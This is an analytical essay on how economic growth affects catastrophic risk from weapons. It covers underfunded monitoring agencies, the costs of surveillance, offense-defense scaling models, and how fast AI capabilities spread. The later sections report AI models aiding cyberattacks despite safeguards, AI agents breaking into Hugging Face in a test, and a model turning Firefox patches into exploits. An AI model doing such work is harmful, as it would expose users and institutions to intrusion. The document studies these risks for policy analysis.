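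Firms may behave in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. More money for each firm always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

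A small group that ignores the planner is a harder case. Suppose that such outsiders have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of destroying civilization, about a hundredth of the simulation's present hazard. Suppose also that this chance grows in proportion to the number of capable actors, that the Pareto exponent is 1, and that nobody improves the defenses. The table shows how long it would take for the cumulative chance of a catastrophe to reach 50%.

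| Growth of outsiders' budgets | Price of the program | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | steady | 365 |
| 2% a year | falls 10% a year | 72 |
| 30% a year | steady | 37 |
| 30% a year | falls 10% a year | 28 |

Even if the planner removed every other danger, the total risk would still be infinite. This would be true even if the number of capable actors stopped growing, because a constant hazard adds up to an infinite total over unlimited time.

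Faster growth still lowers the risk of a catastrophe before society reaches a given level of wealth. If the price stays constant, the chance that outsiders cause one before their budgets have grown a hundredfold is about 5% at 2% growth and 0.4% at 30%. If a reliable defense became affordable at that level of wealth, the faster-growing economy would be more likely to reach it without a catastrophe.

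Richer outsiders may also value their own lives more and so be less inclined to try. That would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though.

The planner cannot stop outsiders with a ban that they ignore, but can spend on finding and intercepting them. Whether this is enough depends on α and β again. The number of able actors grows at the log rate a(g + d), where a is the Pareto exponent and d is the rate at which the program's price falls. If that number drives the hazard and technology grows at the rate g, then

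α = a(g + d) / g

If a is between 1 and 1.5 and the price is steady, α is also between 1 and 1.5. This is below the simulation's β of 2, so the planner can keep up with the hazard. With 2% growth and a price that falls 10% a year, α is between 6.3 and 9.5. No level of spending would bring the hazard down for good unless giving up 1% of consumption cut it by more than about 6% to 9%. With 30% growth and the same falling price, α is between 1.4 and 2.1, close to β.

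The optimistic result therefore holds best when weapons become affordable because budgets grow, since larger budgets also provide money for defense. It is much weaker when the price falls on its own, which is the more relevant case at ordinary growth rates. The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the price falls by 10% a year forever, which no price does, but too optimistic in assuming that the planner's spending works as well against people in hiding as against people who obey the law.

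β may be far above 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That sum is about 0.06% of the world's consumption over the period, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that the estimate implies a β of at least 87. Even an α of 9.5 would then be manageable, at least for the first dollars spent. Later spending would probably reduce risk less, and the estimate covers all existential risks, not just attacks by small groups.

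A β that high would also mean that the world has no such planner, because with the simulation's other values, the planner would have begun giving up consumption for safety decades ago. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough, and note that Shulman and Thornley think existing policy is far from optimal.

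## What governments spend on monitoring and defense

In the growth models, a richer society gives up a larger share of its income for safety. If real governments behave this way, the budgets of organizations that watch for weapons programs should grow faster than the world economy. The nuclear inspectors' budget has grown more slowly, and some of the international organizations ran short of cash in 2026, though American intelligence agencies have done better.

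### The nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget consists of the dues its members owe. About two-fifths of it pays for verification, which means checking that governments keep nuclear material out of weapons. The table's 2003 figure comes from the Acronym Institute's *Budget Breakthrough, Mounting Challenges* (2003), its 2007 figure from the Arms Control Association, and its 2026 figure from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). World output was about $39 trillion, $58 trillion and $120 trillion in those years.

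| Year | Regular budget | October 2026 dollars | Per $1 million of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $245 million | $449 million | $6.30 |
| 2007 | $370 million | $602 million | $6.30 |
| 2026 | €442 million | about $510 million | $4.20 |

The last row assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. The apparent fall since 2007 is mostly because the euro bought more dollars then. In euro-area prices, the budget may have grown slightly. Either way, it has lagged far behind the world economy, which is more than 60% larger than in 2007.

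The IAEA also has more to monitor. The amount of nuclear material under its safeguards rose 24% between 2010 and 2018, and the number of facilities rose 12%, according to the agency's *Safeguards in practice*. Its inspectors were responsible for 1,314 sites in 2018 (World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*) and 1,367 in 2023. In 2023 the material came to 235,939 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a first bomb, and the regular safeguards budget was €162 million, or about €690 per significant quantity. Inspectors carried out about 3,000 field checks in both 2018 and 2024.

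The IAEA's flat budgets were a deliberate policy. *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support* (Kessler, 1989) describes a rule of "zero real growth" that the agency's governors had imposed since the early 1980s, under which the budget rose only with prices. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026), written by two former officials, traces the rule to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors. The rule was later replaced by "zero nominal growth", under which the budget does not rise at all. The members chose this for 2026 and 2027, and the IAEA equates it with a cut of 3.8% a year in real terms. If they continued it for a decade and prices rose at that rate, the budget would buy 31% less.

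Donors voluntarily make up part of the difference. The agency lists €159 million of operational work for 2026 that its regular budget does not cover, about a fifth of the €759 million cost of all its planned work for the year. Donors can stop giving at any time, and the former officials warn that voluntary funding gives them too much influence over the agency's priorities.

Spending may understate capacity, though, because monitoring has become more productive. In 2023 the agency had 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, received data remotely from 165 of them and bought 1,768 commercial satellite images. A camera that replaces several visits lets a flat budget cover more sites. But the agency's members seem to doubt that efficiency will be enough. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee in May that the agency would probably need more money to meet its legal obligations,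 and then accepted another frozen budget "in the spirit of consensus".

### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and pandemics

Biological weapons matter more to the growth argument than nuclear ones because they need far less industrial equipment, but governments spend almost nothing on enforcing the ban on them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. A small support unit in Geneva organizes its meetings and helps members implement it. Ord complained in *The Precipice* that this work had a budget of $1.4 million a year (about $1.8 million in today's prices), less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

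Even this sum has been hard to collect. In March 2017 the unit could pay its staff only until the end of April, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). It also depends on donors for some of its help to African governments, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*. CBW Events, which follows the treaty's meetings, notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. If that is right, a norm can protect people cheaply. But it mostly restrains governments, and it did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from trying to make biological weapons.

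The chemical weapons ban does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In late 2026 the organization was short a quarter of its $91 million annual budget and had used up its reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year. The organization planned to pause operations in December, possibly including its work in Syria, where inspectors had found large stocks of chemical weapons that the former government never declared.

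Pandemic preparedness is the clearest test of whether governments learn from a disaster, because COVID-19 killed millions of people. In 2019, members of the World Health Organization approved a core budget of about $3.8 billion for 2020 and 2021, or about $4.8 billion in today's prices. They raised it during the pandemic, but in 2025 they approved $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, which is less than the pre-pandemic budget after inflation. The organization expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*, and delegates warned that its ability to respond to emergencies was suffering. The core budget also pays for much besides pandemics, and governments prepare at home too, so these figures measure only the shared part of the effort.

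### Why each state leaves protection to others

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. Catching a secret weapons program is a public good because the weapon might have been used anywhere.

Suppose one more euro spent on inspections prevents €5 of expected harm worldwide, and each country suffers in proportion to the size of its economy. The largest country, with a quarter of world output, avoids €1.25 of harm for each euro it pays, so it gains by paying. A country with a tenth of world output avoids only 50 cents, so it does better to let others pay. As spending rises, each extra euro prevents less harm, and the largest country stops paying once a euro prevents only €4. The world would gain from more spending until an extra euro prevented only €1.

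Growth does not close this gap. If every economy doubles in size, each country has more to protect and may spend more, but the largest still stops spending when another euro would prevent €4 of damage. If output spread more evenly and the largest country's share fell to 15%, it would stop sooner, when another euro would still prevent about €6.70. The planner in the growth models doesn't face this problem because the models include no one else who might pay.

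The example fits the history of the IAEA fairly well. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the United States paid almost 40% of the cost of safeguards in 1997, counting voluntary contributions. That was well above its share of the world economy. Compulsory dues are supposed to solve the problem by making everyone pay, but members still bargain over the total, and enforcement is weak because a country loses its vote only when it falls more than two years behind.

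Many members therefore pay late. At the end of 2025, members owed €124 million in dues, nearly a third of the year's total, which the EU called unprecedented. By June 2026, the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid for the year, according to an EU statement (2026). The United States and China, which together owe 45% of the dues, were both late.

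The unpaid sums are small for the governments that owe them. Amazon's planned investment for 2026 averages as much in about eight hours as the IAEA's regular budget provides for verification in a year.

American policy explains part of the shortfall. The United States was reportedly limiting its funding to two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that they directly advanced American security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). It also owed the UN about $5 billion in August and planned to pay $850 million of it (Associated Press, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The problem predates the present administration. In September 2023, 44% of the IAEA's members were in arrears, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that he might be unable to pay salaries or keep the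 lights on (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

Other rich members rarely make up the shortfall when the largest contributor withholds its dues. In August 2026 Grossi, who was running for UN secretary-general, said he had not seen any of the big contributors offer to cover unpaid dues to the UN (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*). Doing so would cost a country money and weaken the pressure on the United States to resume paying.

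### Why budgets jump after a shock

Governments tend to increase spending on protection after a disaster. In July 2003 the IAEA's governors agreed to raise its budget by $15 million, or 6%, the first significant increase in more than fifteen years. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that January, and the United States had invaded Iraq in March over weapons that inspectors had not found.

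American counterterrorism spending rose much more. *Counterterrorism Spending* (2018), by a study group at the Stimson Center in Washington, estimated that it grew from about $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008, then fell to $175 billion by 2017. The estimates include the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so a large part of the money paid for fighting abroad. Americans' incomes grew far too little to explain a sixteenfold increase in seven years, but the September 11 attacks had also made another attack seem more likely to them.

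Voters can see the damage after an attack and reward politicians who respond to it. When protection works, voters see no result, so its budget is easy to cut. Governments therefore repeat a cycle of spending too little before a shock, spending heavily after it and then losing interest. How much this cycle matters for the growth argument depends on how bad the first shock is. A government can learn from an attack that kills 3,000 people, but Bostrom worries about weapons that might kill billions the first time they are used.

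### Protection at home

States have a stronger reason to pay for protection at home because they keep most of the benefit. The US government has published the total cost of its civilian and military intelligence agencies for several years since the 1990s.

| Fiscal year | Total | October 2026 dollars | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $26.6 billion | $56 billion | 0.31% |
| 2007 | $63.5 billion | $104 billion | 0.44% |
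| 2010 | $80.1 billion | $124 billion | 0.54% |
| 2024 | $106.3 billion | $115 billion | 0.37% |

Adjusted for inflation, spending doubled between 1997 and 2024, and its share of output rose slightly, as the wealth effect on safety predicts. But nearly all of the rise came after September 11, and the share has fallen by about a third since 2010. Most of the money goes to watching foreign governments and supporting the armed forces, and the totals do not show how much of it would help find a small group building a weapon.

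AI could make this spending more effective. Agencies already collect far more images, messages and financial records than their staff can read, so cheap machine analysis would be especially valuable to them. The same systems could help a builder disguise purchases or invent a plausible business, but a single mistake may be enough to expose the program.

### The price of watching everyone

Cheap analysis would also make near-universal monitoring possible. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Paying people $20 an hour to watch each wearer around the clock instead would cost about $175,000 per wearer a year, or twelve times world output in total.

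Bostrom suggests that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. That holds only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Covering the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), or 0.8% of the adjusted figure (about $135 trillion).

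At October 2026 prices, $140 per person is about $185. For 8.3 billion people, the total is $1.54 trillion, or 1.28% of world output at market exchange rates. This share has hardly changed in seven years because prices and population rose along with output. The total is nearly 8,000 times the IAEA's regular budget for verification.

The $185 also has to pay for the cameras, the data links and the officers. Even if all of it went to officers at $20 an hour, it would buy about nine hours of human attention per person a year, and software alone would have to review the other 8,750 hours.

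The table shows how the share would fall from 1.28% if the population stayed level.

| World growth | Price of monitoring one person | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | steady | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 2% a year | falls 10% a year | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| 30% a year | steady | 0.09% | 0.007% |
| 30% a year | falls 10% a year | 0.03% | 0.001% |

At ordinary growth rates, this spending shrinks as a share of output mainly because the price falls, as with weapons programs. Officers' wages would limit the decline because they rise with the rest of the economy. If wages were half of the cost and rose as fast as output, the share could never drop below 0.64%.

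Bostrom argues that the system would probably save money even at $140, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. This is plausible if the system works as he describes, but he doesn't estimate the savings. His price is also an assumption about the future, not a quote from a supplier.

### When able actors multiply faster than the budget

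A system that watches everyone costs the same no matter how many people can afford a weapon. But existing agencies have to choose whom to watch, so that number matters for them.

Suppose an agency has $100 million a year to watch 1,000 able actors, or $100,000 each. If the economy grows 2% a year and the program's price falls 10% a year, the Pareto count gives about 12,200 able actors after 20 years with an exponent a of 1, and about 42,700 with an exponent of 1.5. The table shows what the agency could then spend on each one, in today's money.

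| What happens to the budget | Per actor, a = 1 | Per actor, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| grows 2% a year with the economy | $12,200 | $3,500 |
| rises only with prices | $8,200 | $2,300 |
| stays frozen while prices rise 3.8% a year | $3,900 | $1,100 |

Even if a budget grows as fast as the economy, spending per actor falls by 88% to 97%. Freezing the budget, as the IAEA's members have done, cuts the remaining spending per actor by about two-thirds.

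Cheaper monitoring could make up for this. If m is the log rate at which the price of watching one actor falls, and the budget grows with the economy at the rate g, the agency can keep watching each actor as closely as before when

m = a(g + d) − g

where d is again the rate at which the program's price falls. If a is 1, then m equals d, so monitoring only has to get cheaper as fast as the weapon does. With a at 1.5, its price would have to fall about 15% a year. Machine analysis might manage that for a while. The work of human investigators would not, because their pay rises with the economy.

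The agency can also avoid the problem by watching things that every builder needs. The IAEA tracks nuclear material and equipment, and the number of places that hold them does not rise just because more people become rich. The calculation is therefore most worrying for weapons that need little special equipment, because their builders have no particular supplier for the agency to watch.

### Limits that money does not measure

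Bostrom says "almost nothing" about the downsides of surveillance beyond listing them, because he thinks they are well known. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, majorities could use it to impose their beliefs on everyone else, and ordinary people might stop saying anything unusual because someone might be listening. The $140 figure doesn't include these harms, so people willing to pay 1% of their income for safety might still reasonably refuse surveillance at any price.

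False alarms would also do harm. At Bostrom's figure of one willing attacker per million people, a world of 8.3 billion would contain about 8,300. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even then, the limit would be 830,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would imprison 8.3 million, or a thousand for every plotter.

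The people who run a monitoring system may abuse it. Bostrom proposes spreading control among several independent parties, who would all have to consent before the system could operate, and limiting what any official could see. He thinks clever design might make such a system hard to subvert, but leaves open how likely this is in practice. A government that controlled those parties would defeat the safeguard.

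States can also refuse inspections, and money helps little when they do. Iran is an example, although war as well as policy has kept inspectors out. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had had no access for almost a year to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025, and that it could not verify the whereabouts of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By September Grossi was saying that Iran was not cooperating and that he did not expect inspectors to return soon, according to Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026). He added that the agency was losing its institutional memory of the program, so returning inspectors would have gaps in their records that more funding could not fill.

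If a small group could make a weapon that kills billions, one country's refusal to monitor could undo the monitoring everywhere else, because the group could move to that country. Bostrom accepts that other states might then have to force it to comply, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He doubts that they would agree in time. During the Cold War, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament, even though both knew that nuclear war could destroy them and, by his estimate, eliminating most of the weapons would have saved more than $10 trillion.

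Building a monitoring system would take years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for anyone who later wanted to misuse it.

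## Attack and defense when both sides grow richer

Governments have not reliably spent a rising share of income on protection, so a fair starting point is to assume that attackers' and defenders' budgets all grow by the same factor. Whether people then become safer depends on how damage varies with each side's spending.

### Contests and thresholds

In a contest, the outcome depends on what each side spends compared with the other. Economists describe it with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each invests. One of the simplest puts the attacker's chance at

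A / (A + D)

where A is now the attacker's spending and D the defender's. If both sides spend ten times as much, the tens cancel and the chance stays the same.

In a threshold case, a fixed sum buys a weapon that causes catastrophic damage whatever anyone else spends, so growth alone lets more actors afford it. The table uses the same numbers for both cases. A group with $100 million faces a defender that spends $10 billion. The weapon costs $40 billion, and 20 actors can already afford it. The last column uses the Pareto count with an exponent of 1.

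| All budgets multiplied by | Group's budget | Group's chance in the contest | Share of the weapon's price it can pay | Actors able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1% | 0.25% | 20 |
| 10 | $1 billion | 1% | 2.5% | 200 |
| 100 | $10 billion | 1% | 25% | 2,000 |
| 400 | $40 billion | 1% | 100% | 8,000 |

The group never gains on the defender, but it ends up able to buy the weapon.

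Most real attacks combine the two, since an attacker has to pay the price and then get past the defense. Suppose every attacker spends exactly $40 billion and succeeds with probability A / (A + D), where A is the attacker's spending and D the defender's. If the defender starts by spending $10 billion, the attacker's chance is 40/50, or 80%. After 400-fold growth the defender spends $4 trillion, and the chance drops to about 1%. With a Pareto exponent of 1, there are also 400 times as many actors able to attack, so if the same share of them do, successes rise only about fivefold. With an exponent of 1.5, successes rise about 99-fold.

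This assumes that the whole defense budget works against every attacker at once, as a vaccine does. A police force, however, has to divide its detectives among suspects. If the defender's budget and the number of attackers both rise 400-fold, spending per attacker stays the same, each attacker's chance of success does not fall, and the number of successful attacks rises 400-fold. Growth is therefore much less dangerous where one defense protects against every attacker.

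### When scale changes the odds

In the formula A / (A + D), only the ratio of A to D matters. Scholars of war have often made the same assumption. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, as the ratio of attacker's to defender's spending that the attacker needs to win. On this definition, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million.

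Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reject that assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They hold the ratio between the two sides' investments fixed, let both investments grow, and calculate how the attacker's expected success changes. They do this for a ground invasion and for the search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder into a computer system.

In the invasion model, a border has N points where the attacker might strike. At most M troops can fight usefully at any one point, and the attacker needs B times as many troops as the defender to break through there. The defender does not know where the blow will fall and spreads its D troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at as many points as it can fill. At each of those points, the force that gets through is

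M − B × D/N

or nothing if that number is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with 10 points and a B of 2, and they count troops in units of M. If each side has two units, the attacker fills two points and faces a fifth of a unit at each, so 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 gets through at each point, or 1.2 in total. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit everywhere and nothing gets through.

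In the software model, a system contains N vulnerabilities. Each side finds some at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so until either side has found them all, the expected number is

A × (N − D) / N

The table gives the results for two equally matched sides, with 10 points on the border and 10 vulnerabilities in the system.

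| Each side's investment | Force that breaks through | Usable vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, growth in both sides' resources favors the attacker at first and then the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides have few resources, the attacker can exploit a gap in the defense. The gaps run out as the defender covers more of the border or finds more of the flaws. The idea is old in military thinking, and the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a front needs a certain density of troops to hold. France left its Belgian border outside the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense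 would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

The software formula also shows how long the bad phase could last. If the attacker spends no more than twice as much as the defender, its haul peaks when the defender finds half of the vulnerabilities. An attacker with a larger advantage finds all of them before then, so its haul peaks sooner. If two evenly matched sides each find a tenth of the vulnerabilities today and both budgets grow 2% a year, the haul rises for 81 years and reaches zero 35 years after that. If both budgets grow 30% a year, the haul rises for about six years and reaches zero less than three years later.

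But programmers keep writing new software. If the number of vulnerabilities grew as fast as the budgets, the defender would always find the same share of them, and the attacker would keep finding more to exploit as its budget grew. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the defender wins in the long run only if it finds vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

### Which weapons follow the pattern

The pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, the attacker can find weak points before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

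Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow a model in which the expected number of missiles that hit a ship is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. With P at 70% and Q at 80%, ten missiles against ten interceptors score 2.4 hits, and a hundred against a hundred score 24. To hold the hits near 2.4 when the attacker fires a hundred missiles, the defender needs about 300 interceptors. The attacker has bought ten times as much and the defender has to buy thirty times as much. A wall of interceptors dense enough to stop everything is doubtful, because they would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, so swarms might eventually reach saturation, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

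For weapons of mass destruction, the expected number of successful attacks is a poor measure of the danger, because one success may be enough. Suppose a defender has found nine of ten vulnerabilities and each attacker finds one at random. A single attacker has a 10% chance of finding the flaw the defender missed. With ten attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. Growth in the number of capable attackers therefore cancels most of the benefit of a nearly complete defense until the defender finds the last flaw.

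The four conditions suggest that nuclear weapons are easier to stop early than late. Inspectors may miss secret sites, but they can cover every declared one, whereas no government can screen every route a finished bomb might take into a city. There is no comparable list of sites for biological weapons. A vaccine against one disease also leaves people vulnerable to others, so a defense that works against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, comes closer to saturation.

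### Whether the balance changes at all

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the advantage much between attack and defense. In "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes", he points out that the death rate in wars has varied widely since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, despite every revolution in weaponry. Computing and genome sequencing have become vastly cheaper without a matching rise in harm from cyberattacks or biological attacks. He suggests that every attacker is also a defender, since an invader has to hold the territory it takes and a hacker has to protect their own machines. Defenders also adapt. When accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from a distance, his guards put him behind armored glass.

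There are good counterexamples for particular kinds of war. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe write that machine guns and barbed wire had tilted land war far toward defense before 1914, and that most analysts failed to notice. They think the effects of a change in quantity are easier to predict than the effects of a new kind of weapon, because armies learn how to use a new weapon by trial and error.

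War deaths are also a weak measure of the balance between attack and defense. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an online reply to Tabarrok, notes that theorists expect more wars when attack is easy but longer ones when defense is strong, as in the First World War. So total deaths might stay level while the balance shifted. The link between easy attack and frequent war is also disputed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the historical record reverses the usual view of military technology. One reason he gives is that easy attack makes a war's outcome more uncertain, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one.

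The reply's more serious objection is that a stable average is little reassurance about the worst case. Conflicts that killed more than 100 people in every 100,000 worldwide were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. A reader of the reply offers another explanation. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people, he says, but barely changed the global death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. If he is right, weapons may be no deadlier to those who fight, but more places now suffer losses at the same time. That would still raise the risk of civilization collapsing, because fewer places would remain unharmed to help the others recover.

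Even a long record can contain no such event. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. At today's population, the expected toll is 830,000 deaths a year, but there is a 55% chance that six centuries would pass without an attack. The defenders Tabarrok describes would have nothing to adapt to until the first one came.

Most recorded wars were also fought between people who wanted usable land and subjects afterward, which limited what they were willing to do. Someone who wants only destruction is not trying to hold territory and may have little of their own to protect, so the symmetry behind Tabarrok's explanation does not apply to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

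An essay from The Course Correct goes further and argues that there is no single balance between attack and defense. Their relative cost depends on who is fighting, over what ground and for what purpose, so seizing all of a country may be proportionally easier than seizing half of it. In the essay's hypothetical example, a country seals its borders against an invader. This removes a hostile neighbor's reason for not using a biological weapon, which was fear that the disease would spread home. The example is contrived, but it shows why rich governments cannot assume that buying whatever looks defensive will make them safer.

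### Who gets a new capability first

Equal growth also does not determine whether attackers or defenders gain new abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown analyze this question for AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The cost of training a model to a given standard falls as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

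"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" separates two effects of the falling cost of AI. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets more performance for the same money. The company that spends the most therefore tends to discover new capabilities first and stays ahead while others reach its earlier level. The access effect matters most when an actor only needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and the performance effect matters most when actors compete directly.

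The formula for how long an actor must wait to afford a program also gives the length of this head start. If R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and d now measures how fast the cost of a given performance falls, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln R / (g + d)

years. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be four years behind when budgets are steady and 3.3 years behind when they grow 30% a year. If costs fell twice as fast, the steady-budget lag would be two years. Shared growth and faster progress both leave the leader ahead, but they give it less time to use the lead.

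Pilz and colleagues note that the largest companies have lengthened that lag by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. Stealing a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can erase the lag. The leader may not even be first, because some specialized models need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3.

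A lead also stops being useful at a performance ceiling, where further improvement adds almost nothing and followers catch up. The defender may still have more computers and so run more copies of its models, but in some fields that is not enough. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology, where even a very capable system might not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a somewhat weaker system. Bombs reach a similar ceiling once they can destroy a city, because owning a better bomb does not protect the city.

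### How long the lead lasts now

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, give the best measure of how fast AI abilities spread. The table lists recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general | 4 months |
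| July 2026 | AISI | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure averages the gap since January and equals eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap is slightly wider than in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the opposite trend in cyber abilities, where the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 before two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrowed it. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, concerns the newer GLM-5.3 and uses different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

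Closed models improve so fast that a lag of only a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

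OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a leader might use those months. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), and The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding*, 2026). OpenAI plans to widen access through a program called Daybreak. Staged access lets chosen defenders look for weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool.

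If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model should match Astra's September abilities around March or April 2027. That date is a rough guess, because the lag describes earlier models and Astra may be harder to copy. The release helps only the defenders OpenAI gives access to.

Defenders outside such programs may depend on the same open models that worry others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls that overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics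 in a week.

Repairs take time even when the defender finds a flaw first. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, but in practice users stay exposed until they receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The fixes showed where to look for the flaws. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases at about $1,000 each, which most people in rich countries could afford.

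### Defenses that have to be built

Physical defenses take much longer to deploy than software updates. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman warns that advancing technology could make biological weapons very effective for a period before defenses expand enough to make them useless, and that very fast growth would make this period arrive very quickly. He doesn't estimate how long it would last. COVID-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took about eleven months to go from the published viral genome to the first authorizations in December 2020. Giving half the world's people a first dose took most of another year.

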